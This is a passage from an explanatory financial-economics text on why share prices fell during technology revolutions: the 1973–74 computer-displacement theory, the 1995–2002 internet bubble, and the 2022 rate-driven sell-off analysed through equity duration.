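The full model appears in an earlier working paper, Hobijn and Jovanovic's *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2000). It describes an economy that makes juice, at first only from apples, where shares are claims on the apples that trees produce. News then arrives that orange trees will spring up in T years. Oranges will permanently raise the output of juice, but they will also compete with apples as an ingredient and make apples less valuable. Nobody can trade shares in an orange tree before it exists. Apple trees pay the same dividends until year T, but their price drops on the day of the news because it reflects the lower dividends expected after year T.

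Hobijn and Jovanovic calculate the largest fall this can produce. Suppose a dollar a year from now is worth 96 cents today, and apples become worthless after twelve years, roughly the time from 1973 to the market's recovery. A tree that pays a dollar a year forever, starting today, is worth 1/(1 − 0.96), or $25. After the news, only twelve payments remain, worth (1 − 0.96¹²)/(1 − 0.96), or $9.70. The price falls by 61%, about as much as the S&P 500's multiple did. But they concede that existing companies did not become worthless.

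The same limit applies to any company, because news about cash flows after year twelve can't reduce its value by more than those cash flows are worth today. They make up 51% of the value of Steady, the hypothetical company that grows 3% a year and has a 9% discount rate. If new firms take half of them, Steady's value falls by about 25%. A market made up of companies like Steady would therefore halve only if investors expected new firms to take almost all of the cash flow after year twelve, or if something else went wrong too.

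The model also depends on established companies doing nothing about the threat. Hobijn and Jovanovic give several reasons why they might not adapt: they own old equipment, their staff can't program, and a chief executive with a generous severance deal has little reason to learn anything new. A takeover could replace such managers, but a bidder had to raise a company's value by about 40% to cover the costs. A badly run company could therefore lose a lot of value before anyone bought it.

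The hardest assumption to accept is that investors saw all this coming by early 1973. Intel first advertised its 4004 microprocessor, a computer on a single chip, in late 1971, and had released a second one by the following August. Intel was targeting large industrial companies, but most of their engineers knew nothing about programming. The early buyers were so obscure that someone in Intel's marketing department described the customer list as "not so much Who's Who as Who's That?" If the buyers surprised even Intel, investors would have needed unusual foresight to mark down half of American business because of the chip. Hobijn and Jovanovic allow that the news may have come in stages between 1968 and 1974, and Greenwood and Jovanovic date the decline from the late 1960s. Gradual news is more plausible, but a starting date that can move by five years makes the theory harder to refute.

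### Who lost and who gained

What happened to the companies that traded in 1972 fits the theory fairly well. Relative to GDP, their combined value fell by more than half within a few years and never fully recovered, while the value of the whole market tripled after 1985. Most of the difference came from new firms. Jovanovic found that companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996.

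New companies always replace old ones to some extent, so Hobijn and Jovanovic compared the companies of 1972 with earlier generations at the same age. The 1972 generation started with a larger share of total market value than the others, but its share fell faster, and after 26 years all the generations had about the same share.

They also checked whether industries that came to depend on computers fell further in 1973–74. The table's second column measures that dependence as the proportion of each industry's equipment that was IT.

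| Sector | IT share of equipment | Fall in market value, 1972–74 | Share of the sector's 1998 value in companies from 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 18% | 45% | 80% |
| Transport, communications and utilities | 39% | 46% | 60% |
| Finance, insurance and property | 42% | 50% | 59% |
| Other services | 42% | 72% | 22% |

The order fits the theory, but it depends on how IT use is measured. Manufacturers devoted 34% of their equipment spending to IT between 1974 and 1996, slightly more than the 31% in other services, so the pattern disappears when sectors are ranked by this share. Across 52 narrower sectors, the correlation between the IT share of equipment and the size of the fall is 0.35. IT use therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in how far sectors fell.

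They do even less to explain the part of the fall that all sectors shared. Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, found that every broad industry lost at least 30% of its market value between 1972 and 1974. If displacement was the main cause, industries with little use for computers should have lost less.

Small companies provide mixed evidence. From 1974 to 1982 their shares outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four, and Jovanovic suggests this was because large companies resisted the new technology. A wave of hostile takeovers followed in the 1980s, as one would expect if many large companies were badly run. But small companies did not do better during the fall itself. According to return figures in *New Paradigm* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2000), small growth companies, whose share prices are high relative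 to their current business, lost 35% in 1973, twice as much as large ones. Investors who foresaw that computers would favour young firms could have bid up the small companies already on the market, but apparently did not.

### Oil, recession, inflation and required returns

Hobijn and Jovanovic argue against blaming the fall in share prices on oil, although oil prices rose steeply between October and December 1973 and shares fell in most rich countries at around the same time. They argue that oil made up too small a part of companies' costs to reduce dividends much, and that the large oil shock of 1979 had no visible effect on the stock market's value relative to GDP. Higher oil prices should also hurt current earnings more than distant ones, so the price-earnings multiple should have risen. Share prices in the sectors that used the most oil fell slightly less than in the others. Japan, which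 imported nearly all its oil, was the one leading economy in their comparison whose share prices did not follow the common pattern.

Oil may still have mattered indirectly. In work by Peralta-Alva and Alpanda, which Peralta-Alva describes, expensive energy leads companies to develop energy-saving technology that makes their existing equipment obsolete. This mechanism accounts for more than half of the fall. In a model by Wei, where costlier energy only raises companies' costs, share values drop by just 2%. The larger estimate again depends on a new technology displacing old investments, though that technology isn't the computer. It is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that the shares of heavy oil users fell less.

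A recession alone is too short to explain much of the fall. If Steady lost its entire cash flow for two years and then recovered completely, its value would fall by only about 11%. When Hobijn and Jovanovic controlled for each sector's output growth in 1973–74, the link between IT and falling share prices remained.

Inflation is a stronger explanation, but its effect depends on what investors assumed about growth. American consumer prices rose about 12% in 1974. If investors expect five points more inflation and raise both the discount rate and the growth rate by five points, Steady's value doesn't change. If they raise only the discount rate, from 9% to 14%, its value falls by 45%. Investors would have had to repeat that mistake for a decade to keep prices so low. Inflation can also raise companies' real tax burden, and McGrattan and Prescott estimated that changes in taxes and regulation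 could explain about half of the 1974 collapse. But Peralta-Alva reports that when Bian worked through their model year by year, it produced almost no fall.

Investors may also have demanded a higher inflation-adjusted return. Steady's discount rate would have to rise from 9% to 15% to halve its value. Interest rates can't explain such a rise, because real rates did not increase by much in the 1970s and 1980s, as Hobijn and Jovanovic point out. Investors would have had to see shares as much riskier.

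The return figures from Chan and colleagues fit that explanation. Over the two years, large growth companies lost 46%, while large value companies, which have low share prices relative to their current business, lost 26%. Growth companies also lost more than value companies among small and medium-sized firms. A higher discount rate and a loss of distant profits to new competitors both hurt growth companies most, so the figures don't distinguish between these two causes. They are evidence against any explanation that relies mainly on a few bad years.

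The rise in consumption from 61.5% of GDP in 1973 to 63% in 1974 is weak evidence that people expected computers to make them richer. Such an expectation should have led them to spend more, but consumption's share of GDP would probably have risen anyway, because households usually cut their spending by less than their incomes fall in a recession.

### How much of the fall computers can explain

Peralta-Alva tested the theory against the rest of the economy. He measured share prices by Tobin's q, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their physical assets. It fell by half in 1973–74 and stayed below one until 1990, so buying American companies on the stock market was cheaper than replacing their factories and equipment.

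The number of apple trees in Hobijn and Jovanovic's model is fixed. In Peralta-Alva's model, by contrast, companies can invest less when they learn that a better technology is coming. As long as they still buy some machines of the old type, an existing machine is worth as much as a new one, and q stays at one. q would stay below one for a decade only if companies stopped buying the old machines altogether. The country's capital stock would then have shrunk by about 5% a year from 1974 to 1984, but it grew by 27% over the decade. News about a future technology alone has no effect on q in his model.

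He then assumed that the new technology arrived in 1974 and companies could use it immediately. If it is 50% more productive than the old one, q falls by as much as it really did. But in the model, companies also rush to build the new equipment, so investment as a share of output jumps by 57% and stays high for fifteen years. Output also grows faster than its usual trend, whereas the actual American economy slowed down.

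The model fits better when he adds a productivity slowdown that began in the same years. From 1973 to 1989, productivity growth was only a third of its average over the previous 25 years, and the slowdown was concentrated in industries that did not produce IT or use much of it. With both the new technology and the slowdown, the model roughly matches output, investment and consumption, and q falls by 20%, two-fifths of the actual fall. Part of that 20% drop comes from the slowdown. In the model, q also recovers immediately, but actual q stagnated for a decade.

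His estimate may still be too low, because he assumes perfect competition. Companies in the model never earn more on new investment than investors require, so they have no excess profits for new firms to take. In Mauboussin and Callahan's example, such profits make up 36% of a company's value. Peralta-Alva defends the assumption with evidence that industries became, if anything, more concentrated between 1974 and 1984, and that old companies' cash flows did not fall when new companies' rose. Losing excess profits also can't explain a q below one, since a company without them should still be worth what its assets cost. For q to fall that low, some of those assets must have become less useful, or investors must have demanded a higher return.

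A rough calculation from Jovanovic's figures gives a similar fall. The share of the stock market's value belonging to companies listed before 1935 shrank by 2.2% a year until the early 1970s, and by 3.4% a year after 1974. If Steady's cash flow eroded by an extra 1.2 percentage points a year forever, its value would drop by about 17%. Share of market value is only a proxy for cash flow, and new listings reduce it even when old companies are doing well. But both calculations suggest that displacement might explain a fall of about a fifth, and that the rest had another cause.

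### Displacement risk

Shareholders can lose from a technology that makes the economy richer, even if computers explain only part of the 1973–74 fall. For example, if existing firms pay out 100 a year with no growth and investors require an 8% return, the firms are worth 1,250. Investors then learn that a new technology will raise total payouts to 120 a year after year twelve, but that new firms will pay out 60 of this and payouts from existing firms will fall to 60.

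| | Before the news | Just after the news | Twelve years later, when the new firms list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firms | 1,250 | 1,051 | 750 |
| New firms | 0 | 298 | 750 |
| Existing and new firms together | 1,250 | 1,349 | 1,500 |
| Value of the stock market | 1,250 | 1,051 | 1,500 |

The news raises the value of all future payouts by 8%, but the stock market falls by 16% because the new firms aren't listed yet. The market falls further as year twelve approaches, then doubles when the new firms list. An investor who held the whole market from the start still owns only the existing firms, now worth 750. Buying the new firms costs another 750, so their listing raises the market's value but gives that investor none of the gain.

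Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas called this danger displacement risk in *Displacement risk and asset returns* (2012). In their model, innovation reduces the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Older workers who own shares in those firms may therefore lose both wealth and earnings. They can't fully insure themselves by buying part of future innovators' gains in advance, because many of those innovators belong to later generations and can't yet sign a contract.

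Investors can't diversify this risk away by owning more of the existing companies, so they require a higher return for bearing it. If the news in the example also raised the required return from 8% to 9%, the existing firms' value would fall to 953, a loss of 24% instead of 16%. Because displacement can lower expected cash flows and raise the discount rate at the same time, the two explanations of ServiceNow's price are even harder to separate. The theory also offers a reason why value companies have earned higher average returns than growth companies. Growth companies are more likely to gain from innovation, so investors accept a lower return in exchange for protection against displacement. In 1973–74, however, growth companies lost more than value companies, so they didn't provide that protection.

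Owning shares in the innovating companies only partly solves the problem. In *Left Behind*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2020) model an economy where some of the gains go to inventors, who can't sell claims on ideas they haven't had yet, so shareholders miss those gains even when they own the company that uses the idea. In *Drifting apart*, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) emphasise firms that don't yet exist. They observe that new firms account for a significant part of the growth in total market value, and argue that the gains from creating them go to a small part of the population.

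The later the winning companies list, the more of their gains ordinary shareholders miss. Intel went public in October 1971, so investors in 1973 could buy at least one of the companies behind the new technology, but Microsoft did not list until 1986. In April 2026, The Breakdown's *Friday Charts*, a financial newsletter, argued that AI differs from the computer revolution because many likely winners, such as chip makers and cloud providers, were already listed, and their gains had more than offset the losses of the companies that AI threatened. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private. *Friday Charts* forecast that their listings, together with SpaceX's, would add at least $3 trillion to the total value of American shares. But investors who bought at the listings would be paying for gains that had already gone to the companies' founders, employees and early backers.

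## Internet and telecom stocks, 1995–2002

In 1973, few of the companies that would gain most from computers were on the stock market. In the late 1990s, investors who believed in the internet could buy shares in its likely winners. Netscape, which made an early web browser, listed in August 1995, and the online bookseller Amazon listed in May 1997. It was hard to decide how much to pay for a young company whose profits, if it ever made any, were many years away.

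The Nasdaq Composite, an American index made up largely of technology shares, rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to 5,049 on 10 March 2000. It then fell 78%, to 1,114 on 9 October 2002, and did not close above its peak until April 2015. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) found that shares on the older New York exchanges rose and fell much less. Goldman Sachs compared the American market's dependence on distant profits in 2026 to this boom.

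Most people call the episode a bubble, meaning that prices rose higher than investors had good reason to pay. Economists still disagree about whether it was one, because a price can turn out to be far too high and still have been reasonable when investors paid it.

### Cisco, Amazon and Global Crossing

Cisco sold the equipment that directs traffic around the internet. Its sales grew 55% in the financial year that ended in July 2000. On 27 March 2000 its shares closed at $80.06, and it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its profit for the financial year was $0.36 a share, or $0.53 before acquisition costs and some other items. The March closing price was about 150 times the higher figure.

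*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) shows how to work out the growth that such a price requires. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, the company pays no dividends, and its shares sell for 20 times earnings after ten years. A buyer at $80 then needs a price of about $207 in 2010, which requires Cisco to earn about $10.40 a share. To reach that level, earnings must grow 35% a year for ten years from $0.53 a share, or 40% a year from $0.36.

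Cisco earned $1.33 a share in 2010, up 14% a year from the lower starting figure. That growth was very good by ordinary standards. Chan and colleagues measured ten-year growth in earnings per share for American companies between 1951 and 1998, counting only those that were profitable at the start and survived the ten years.

| Growth in earnings per share over ten years, per year | All companies | Large companies |
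|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| Exceeded by a quarter of companies | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| Exceeded by a tenth | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| Exceeded by one in fifty | 33.4% | 23.8% |

Cisco grew faster than about three-quarters of large companies, but investors who bought at the peak still lost most of their money. To justify the price they paid, Cisco would have had to grow at a rate that fewer than one in fifty large companies achieved.

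Cisco's shares fell 89%, to $8.60 in October 2002. The company lost money in 2001 after writing off $2.2 billion of inventory it could not sell, and its sales in 2002 were no higher than in 2000. But a couple of bad years can't explain so large a fall, just as the recession couldn't explain the one in 1973–74. Investors must have lowered their expectations for much later years, or started to require a higher return.

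Profit grew to $2.55 a share in the 2025 financial year, seven times the figure for 2000, but the share price did not pass its March 2000 close until December 2025. By then the price had fallen from 222 times annual profit to about 31 times, which offset the entire increase in profit.

Amazon's shares peaked at $107 on 10 December 1999, when the company had never made a quarterly profit. (Share figures here are not adjusted for the twenty-for-one split in 2022.) By 28 September 2001 they had fallen 94%, to $6, although Amazon's sales nearly doubled between 1999 and 2001. The company had borrowed about $2 billion, and investors worried that it would run out of cash before the distant profits arrived. It survived, made its first annual profit in 2003, and generated $2.9 billion of free cash flow in 2009. That was about $6.60 a share, more than the share price in September 2001.

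Whether Amazon's peak price of $107 in December 1999 was too high depends on how long an investor held the shares. They ended 2009 at $135. An investor who knew that in advance and wanted to earn 10% a year would have paid only $52 at the peak. But someone who paid $107 and held until the end of 2015 earned more than 11% a year. The low of $6 wasn't obviously a mistake either. It was a fair price if the shares had a one-in-ten chance of reaching $135 by the end of 2009 and a nine-in-ten chance of becoming worthless. Two other online retailers, eToys and Webvan, went bankrupt in 2001.

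Global Crossing laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans. It was worth $47 billion in 1999, never had a profitable year, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. Its shareholders lost everything, even though they were right that internet traffic would grow enormously. Rivals were laying fibre at the same time, and the price of carrying data collapsed. Pástor and Veronesi noted in 2009 that billions of dollars' worth of fibre from the 1990s was still unused. Global Crossing borrowed to grow, and faster growth lowers a company's value when its new investments earn less than investors require.

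### Why uncertainty can raise a share's value

Investors in 1999 could not know that Amazon would thrive and Global Crossing would go bankrupt. Such uncertainty about growth can raise a stock's value. At a discount rate of 9%, a company certain to grow 3% a year for ever is worth 16.7 times next year's cash flow. If it is equally likely to grow at 1% or at 5%, its expected growth is still 3%, but it is worth 12.5 times cash flow in the bad case and 25 times in the good one. The average is 18.75, an eighth more than if growth were certain. The multiple is 1/(r − g), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. It is convex in g, rising faster as g approaches r, so the good case adds more than the bad case takes away, as in the ServiceNow example.

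Pástor and Veronesi (2002), in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability*, used this effect to explain the high prices of young companies. They measured these by the market-to-book ratio, M/B, which is the market value of a company's shares divided by the value of shareholders' equity in its accounts. In the simplest version of their theory, competition removes a company's excess profits by year T, so that from then on it is worth only its book value. Until then, book value grows at a constant rate g, which investors don't know. If they think g is normally distributed with mean ḡ and standard deviation σ, and the company pays no dividends, then

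M/B = E[exp((g − r)T)] = exp((ḡ − r)T + σ²T²/2)

The last term, the effect of uncertainty, grows quickly with T, the time before competition catches up. If σ is five percentage points, uncertainty raises the value by 13% when T is ten years and by 65% when T is twenty. (The introduction to the 2002 draft gives the term as σ²T/2, but T has to be squared if the company's growth rate is fixed but unknown.)

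This works only if investors don't demand a higher return for the uncertainty. In the theory they don't, because a young company's prospects have little to do with the rest of the economy, so an investor who owns shares in many companies can diversify that risk away.

The theory implies that a company's market-to-book ratio should fall as it ages, even if nothing goes wrong, because investors gradually learn its growth rate. Pástor and Veronesi tested this on American companies from 1963 to 2000 and found that a typical one-year-old company had a ratio over 5% higher than an otherwise identical two-year-old. Among companies that paid no dividends, whose value depends more on distant growth, the difference was over 12%, and between one-year-olds and five-year-olds it was almost 27%. The link with age remained after they controlled for the companies' later profits and share returns, so it doesn't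 seem to come only from investors expecting too much of new companies.

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) applies the theory to the boom by estimating how uncertain investors would have to be about growth for the Nasdaq's peak price to make sense. Such uncertainty should also make share prices move a lot when news arrives, so the estimate can be checked against volatility. The level of uncertainty that justified the price implied volatility about as high as the Nasdaq's actual volatility. This shows that the prices were possible without irrationality, but shares would also have been volatile if investors kept overreacting to news.

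The theory explains the crash less well. Gradual learning might lower a young company's valuation by a quarter over four years, but the Nasdaq lost 78% in 31 months.

### How a successful technology can make share prices fall

Pástor and Veronesi (2009) try to explain the crash without assuming irrational investors. Their model has an old economy, which produces almost everything, and a new economy, a small group of companies trying out a new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would raise productivity if everyone used it. Investors learn by watching these companies, and the old economy adopts the technology only if the expected gain is large enough to justify the risk and the cost. In the baseline simulations, the chance of adoption at the start is about 2%.

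While adoption is unlikely, the technology's failure would hardly affect anyone's wealth, so investors don't require a higher return for the risk. If the small companies do well, investors expect more cash from them and their share prices rise. But good results also make it likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. If it then disappointed, all shares would fall at once, and diversification wouldn't protect investors. Investors therefore require a higher return, which lowers prices. For companies in the new economy, this eventually lowers prices by more than the better cash flows raise them.

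Good news about cash flow might lower a stock's price if the discount rate rises enough at the same time. If expected cash flow at Steady, the hypothetical company that grows 3% a year, rises from 100 to 150 while the discount rate rises from 9% to 13%, the company's value falls from 1,667 to 1,500.

The effect can be much larger in the model. The new companies' expected cash flows are practically the same whether their technology is just promising enough for the economy to adopt or falls just short. But under the paper's formulas and baseline parameters, the companies are worth about 80% less if the economy adopts the technology, purely because investors require a higher return.

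Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model never expect a crash. Across 50,000 simulated histories, they earned on average the return they had expected. The rise and fall in stock prices appears when a researcher selects the few histories in which the technology succeeded. People who study railways and the internet make the same selection because they already know those technologies spread.

For the internet, Pástor and Veronesi kept their baseline parameters but shortened the period before adoption from eight years to six. On average, the new economy's market value in the model rises fivefold and then falls by half. Its market-to-book ratio drops by 4.5 in 2.7 years. The Nasdaq's actual ratio fell by 5.3 over the same length of time, from 8.5 to 3.2.

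Pástor and Veronesi's most distinctive evidence concerns beta, which here measures how much the Nasdaq tended to move when the New York exchanges moved by 1%. If the internet's risks were spreading to the whole economy, beta should have risen. It doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002, close to the increase in their model. The yearly volatility of the New York exchanges also rose, from 8% in 1995 to 21% at the end of 2002. They argue that theories of irrational investors usually make no predictions about beta, and so are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

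But beta could also have risen because the same enthusiasm and disappointment affected technology shares on both Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, where AOL, the internet provider, and Lucent, a maker of telecom equipment, traded. That would have made shares on the two exchanges move together more closely even without any change in the economy's real risks.

Evidence from individual companies is harder to explain that way. Pástor and Veronesi describe a study by Bharath and Viswanathan of 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites between 1995 and 2004. Those that launched before March 2000 became riskier mainly in company-specific ways, while those that launched later became more exposed to movements in the whole market, as the model predicts.

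They also tested the model on American railways before the Civil War. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell 58% and other shares 34%, while the railways' beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. This pattern fits the model, but each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly returns, and there was also a banking panic in 1857.

The model leaves out large-scale investment, so it can't explain why companies like Global Crossing laid so much fibre that nobody used. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge this and accept that irrationality may have contributed to both the overinvestment and the high share prices.

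### What analysts expected and what companies delivered

If investors were merely uncertain, they should have been too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. Their beliefs are hard to observe, but stock analysts publish forecasts of how fast each company's earnings will grow over the next three to five years. Chan and colleagues ranked companies by these forecasts at the end of each year from 1982, divided them into five groups, and followed their earnings for up to five years. The last column shows each group as a single portfolio, weighted by market value.

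| Group | Median forecast | Median growth over five years | Growth of the portfolio's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest forecasts | 6.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Second | 10.2% | 6.5% | 10.7% |
| Third | 12.3% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Highest forecasts | 22.4% | 9.5% | 11.3% |

Analysts expected the typical company in the top group to grow 22.4% a year, and it grew 9.5%. Even 9.5% overstates the group's growth, because about 38% of its companies disappeared between the first year and the fifth. The median company in the top group outgrew the median company in the bottom group by 7.5 percentage points a year. But the bottom group's dividend yield was 5.9 points higher, and paying higher dividends leaves less money to reinvest. The forecasts therefore added little to what an investor could have guessed from dividends alone.

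The top group's combined earnings grew only 11.3% a year, half of what analysts had forecast. Unlike a median, this portfolio figure reflects how large the biggest successes were, because it includes companies in proportion to their size at the start. It therefore partly addresses the convexity argument for high prices, which is that a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

Chan and colleagues also checked whether fast growth tends to continue. They found that 3.0% of companies had earnings growth above the median five years in a row, about the same as the 3.1% expected by chance. Among technology and pharmaceutical companies, the proportion was 4.1%, or 14 out of 331, compared with ten expected by chance. Sales growth was more persistent, with 6.3% of all companies beating the median five years in a row. But a company can increase its sales by cutting prices, and sales growth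 can be worth little to shareholders, as it was at Global Crossing.

The earnings data end in 1998, so these results don't rely on hindsight about the crash. At the end of 1999, shares priced at about 100 times forecast earnings made up about 12% of US stock market value. Chan and colleagues calculated that if such a company grew at 14.7% a year, faster than three-quarters of all companies, it would need 38 years, rather than ten, to justify its price.

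Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* that analysts keep making this mistake because people exaggerate the probability of whatever recent news has made more likely. Companies with fast-growing earnings do include more future giants than other companies. In the paper's words, fast growth "predicts future Googles but not as many as analysts believe."

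A small exaggeration of this kind can have a large effect on price, because the convexity that justifies a high price for an uncertain company also makes the price very sensitive to mistakes about unlikely successes. Suppose a young company has a one-in-twenty chance of being worth 300 and will otherwise be worth 5. A fair price is 19.75. If investors think the chance is one in ten, they will pay 34.50 and lose 43% on average as they learn the truth.

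Bordalo and colleagues tested this with analysts' long-term forecasts. They found that earnings tended to disappoint after analysts raised a forecast. If analysts had used their information well, the raised forecasts would have been too low as often as too high. In the published version of *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, the researchers fitted the strength of overreaction to the forecasts and the behaviour of earnings, and estimated that analysts react to news about twice as strongly as they should. The researchers also found that share prices overreact over about three years.

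Share returns suggest that investors believed analysts' growth forecasts instead of discounting them, even though analysts may have their own reasons for optimism, such as pleasing the companies they cover. From the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, the tenth of shares with the highest growth forecasts returned about 3% in the following year, compared with about 15% for the tenth with the lowest.

The same pattern appears in the market as a whole. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) combined forecasts for companies in the S&P 500 into an index of expected long-term growth. When the index was high, earnings later fell short of the forecasts and the market's returns were low.

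### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts were designed to explain the rise and fall of the Nasdaq, so that episode can't settle the argument between them. The table compares their predictions.

| Observation | Learning and shared risk | Over-optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of new companies soar, then collapse | Expected if the technology succeeds | Expected |
| Technology shares are very volatile | Expected | Expected |
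| A few expensive companies succeed and most disappoint | Expected | Expected |
| Technology shares' beta rises during the crash | Expected | Possible, but not predicted |
| Raised forecasts are usually too high | Not expected | Expected |
| Shares with high growth forecasts earn low average returns | Not expected | Expected |

Low average returns are especially hard to reconcile with the model of shared risk. If technology shares fell because investors had started to require higher returns for holding them, those shares should have earned more than other shares over the long run. Bad luck, or studying only revolutions that succeeded, could explain one episode of low returns. Neither is nearly as plausible an explanation for more than thirty years of returns on all kinds of shares.

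The accounts also differ on what news should accompany a crash. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, prices fall while the evidence about the technology keeps improving. If investors were too optimistic, prices should fall because companies grow more slowly than investors had hoped. Investors received both kinds of news. The number of web servers rose from about 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001 and 65 million in mid-2005, and American productivity growth rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. Meanwhile, Cisco was writing off unsold equipment. Investors seem to have been broadly right about the internet but to have overestimated how much of its benefit would go to shareholders.

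Pástor and Veronesi's model can partly accommodate this. In one version, workers eventually receive all the gains in productivity, so profits rise only temporarily. Share prices still rise and fall, though less sharply unless other parameters change too.

By a rough calculation, mistaken growth forecasts could explain most of the fall in the most popular shares, but less of the fall in others. If investors expect a company's earnings to grow 22.4% a year for five years and they grow 11.3%, as in Chan and colleagues' top group, later cash flows start from a base 38% lower than expected. A share whose value comes almost entirely from those later cash flows should therefore lose about 38% of its value, half of the Nasdaq's fall. But forecasts were higher than usual at the end of 1999, when analysts expected a tenth of companies to grow by 40% a year or more. If a company with a 40% forecast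 grew 11.3% instead, its share would lose 68%. For shares with lower forecasts, investors must also have expected fast growth to last well beyond five years, or begun to require a higher return.

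## The technology sell-off of 2022: higher interest rates

The discount rate for a share is the yield on safe government bonds plus an equity premium, the extra return investors want for the risk of owning shares. Bond yields are visible every day, and in 2022 they rose steeply. When share prices fell in 1973 and 2000, by contrast, nobody could observe how much the return investors required had risen. Fear of AI had little to do with the 2022 fall in technology shares, because ChatGPT did not appear until 30 November.

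The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had kept its policy rate near zero while inflation rose to 5.7%. According to *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables* (Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2025), many people at the end of 2021 expected inflation to fade without a large rate increase. Instead, the rate ended 2022 about 3.6 percentage points higher than expected, and long-term yields rose with it.

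| | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rate (middle of the target range) | 0.13% | 4.38% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Ten-year yield after inflation | −1.0% | 1.6% |
| Thirty-year yield after inflation | −0.4% | 1.7% |

The S&P 500 lost 19% in 2022 and the Nasdaq Composite 33%. ARK Innovation, a fund that buys young technology companies, many of them unprofitable, lost 67%. Among large American companies, growth shares returned −29% and value shares −8%. Shares with more distant expected cash flows lost more, as one would expect when the discount rate rises. But value indices also included oil companies, whose profits jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine.

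### What a two-point rise does to a share

Because equity duration is the percentage loss from a one-point rise in the discount rate, it is tempting to multiply, so that a two-point rise takes 30% off a share with a duration of 15 and 60% off one with a duration of 30. Both answers are too large. In the constant-growth formula, duration D is 1/(r − g), and a rise of Δ in the discount rate divides the share's value by 1 + DΔ. The loss is therefore

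DΔ/(1 + DΔ)

The table compares this with the straight-line estimate, and with the loss on a share whose cash all arrives in one distant payment.

| Duration | Straight-line loss | Loss with steady growth | Loss with a single payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | 23% | 26% |
| 30 | 60% | 38% | 45% |

A higher discount rate shrinks the most distant cash flows most, so more of the remaining value comes from nearer ones and the next increase causes a smaller percentage loss. With steady growth, a two-point rise cuts a share's duration from 30 to less than 19, but the straight-line estimate keeps it at 30. For a share with a duration of 60, multiplying duration by the two-point rise gives an impossible loss of 120%, while the steady-growth formula gives 55%.

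Inflation-adjusted thirty-year yields rose by about two percentage points in 2022. If the discount rate rose by the same amount and nothing else changed, the S&P 500's fall implies a duration of 12 and the Nasdaq's a duration of 25. ARK's fall implies a duration of about 100, which would put long-run growth within one percentage point of the discount rate. Higher yields could plausibly account for the falls in the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq, but are unlikely to account for ARK's.

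### How to measure a share's duration

A bond has a fixed schedule of payments, so its duration is easy to calculate. A share has no schedule. Dechow, Sloan and Soliman (2004), in *Implied Equity Duration*, constructed one from a company's accounts and its share price. They forecast ten years of cash payments to shareholders, assuming that the company's return on equity drifts towards 12% and its growth towards 6%. Whatever part of the market value those ten years don't account for, they treat as a level stream of payments that starts in year eleven and never ends. Duration is then the average wait for the cash, weighted by present value:

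D = Σ t × PV(CFₜ)/P + (10 + (1 + r)/r) × (P − Σ PV(CFₜ))/P

P is the company's market value, PV(CFₜ) is the present value of the cash paid in year t, and both sums cover years one to ten. The discount rate r is 12% for every company, so the average wait for payments after year ten is 19.3 years.

Their examples from 1999 are Alaska Air and Amazon. Alaska Air's forecast cash flows over the first ten years made up 64% of its market value, with an average wait of 4.8 years. The remaining 36% had the standard wait of 19.3 years, which gives a duration of 10.0 years. Amazon's forecast cash flows were negative until year eight and came to minus 21% of its market value over the decade, so later cash had to supply 121%. Its duration was 23.0 years. Dividing each duration by 1 + r gives the percentage fall in value for a one-point rise in the discount rate, about 9% for Alaska Air and 21% for Amazon.

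The average duration across American companies from 1961 to 1999 was 15.1 years, and half the estimates lay between 13.3 and 17.4. The range is narrow partly because the method uses the same discount rate for every company and assumes no growth after year ten. Under the constant-growth formula, a company expected to grow 7% a year forever has a duration of 50 years at a discount rate of 9%, but the highest estimate in the sample was 32. The method is better for ranking companies by duration than for estimating how far the share prices of the extreme ones would fall when rates rise.

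Market prices make some of these forecasts unnecessary. In *On the Timing and Pricing of Dividends*, van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen (2012) calculated what investors pay for only the next few years of an index's dividends. Before traders had a market in dividend futures, economists could work out that price from options. Suppose an index stands at 100. An investor buys an option to purchase it at 100 in two years and sells someone else the option to deliver it at the same price. Together, the two contracts guarantee that the investor will buy the index for 100 in two years. If the pair costs 2, and the investor sets aside 94.26 today, which will grow to 100 by then at 3% interest, the total cost is 96.26. Buying the index today costs 3.74 more, and the only extra benefit is the dividends paid over those two years, so those dividends must be worth 3.74.

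### Why early cash flows have earned more

Long-duration shares have tended to earn lower returns than short-duration shares, even though investors might be expected to demand a higher return for holding shares that are more sensitive to the discount rate. Dechow and colleagues found that shares with durations below one year returned 33.8% on average over the following year, compared with 9.7% for those with durations of 16 to 20 years. Weber (2018) found that the link between duration and returns was stronger when investor sentiment was high, which suggests that some long-duration shares were overpriced.

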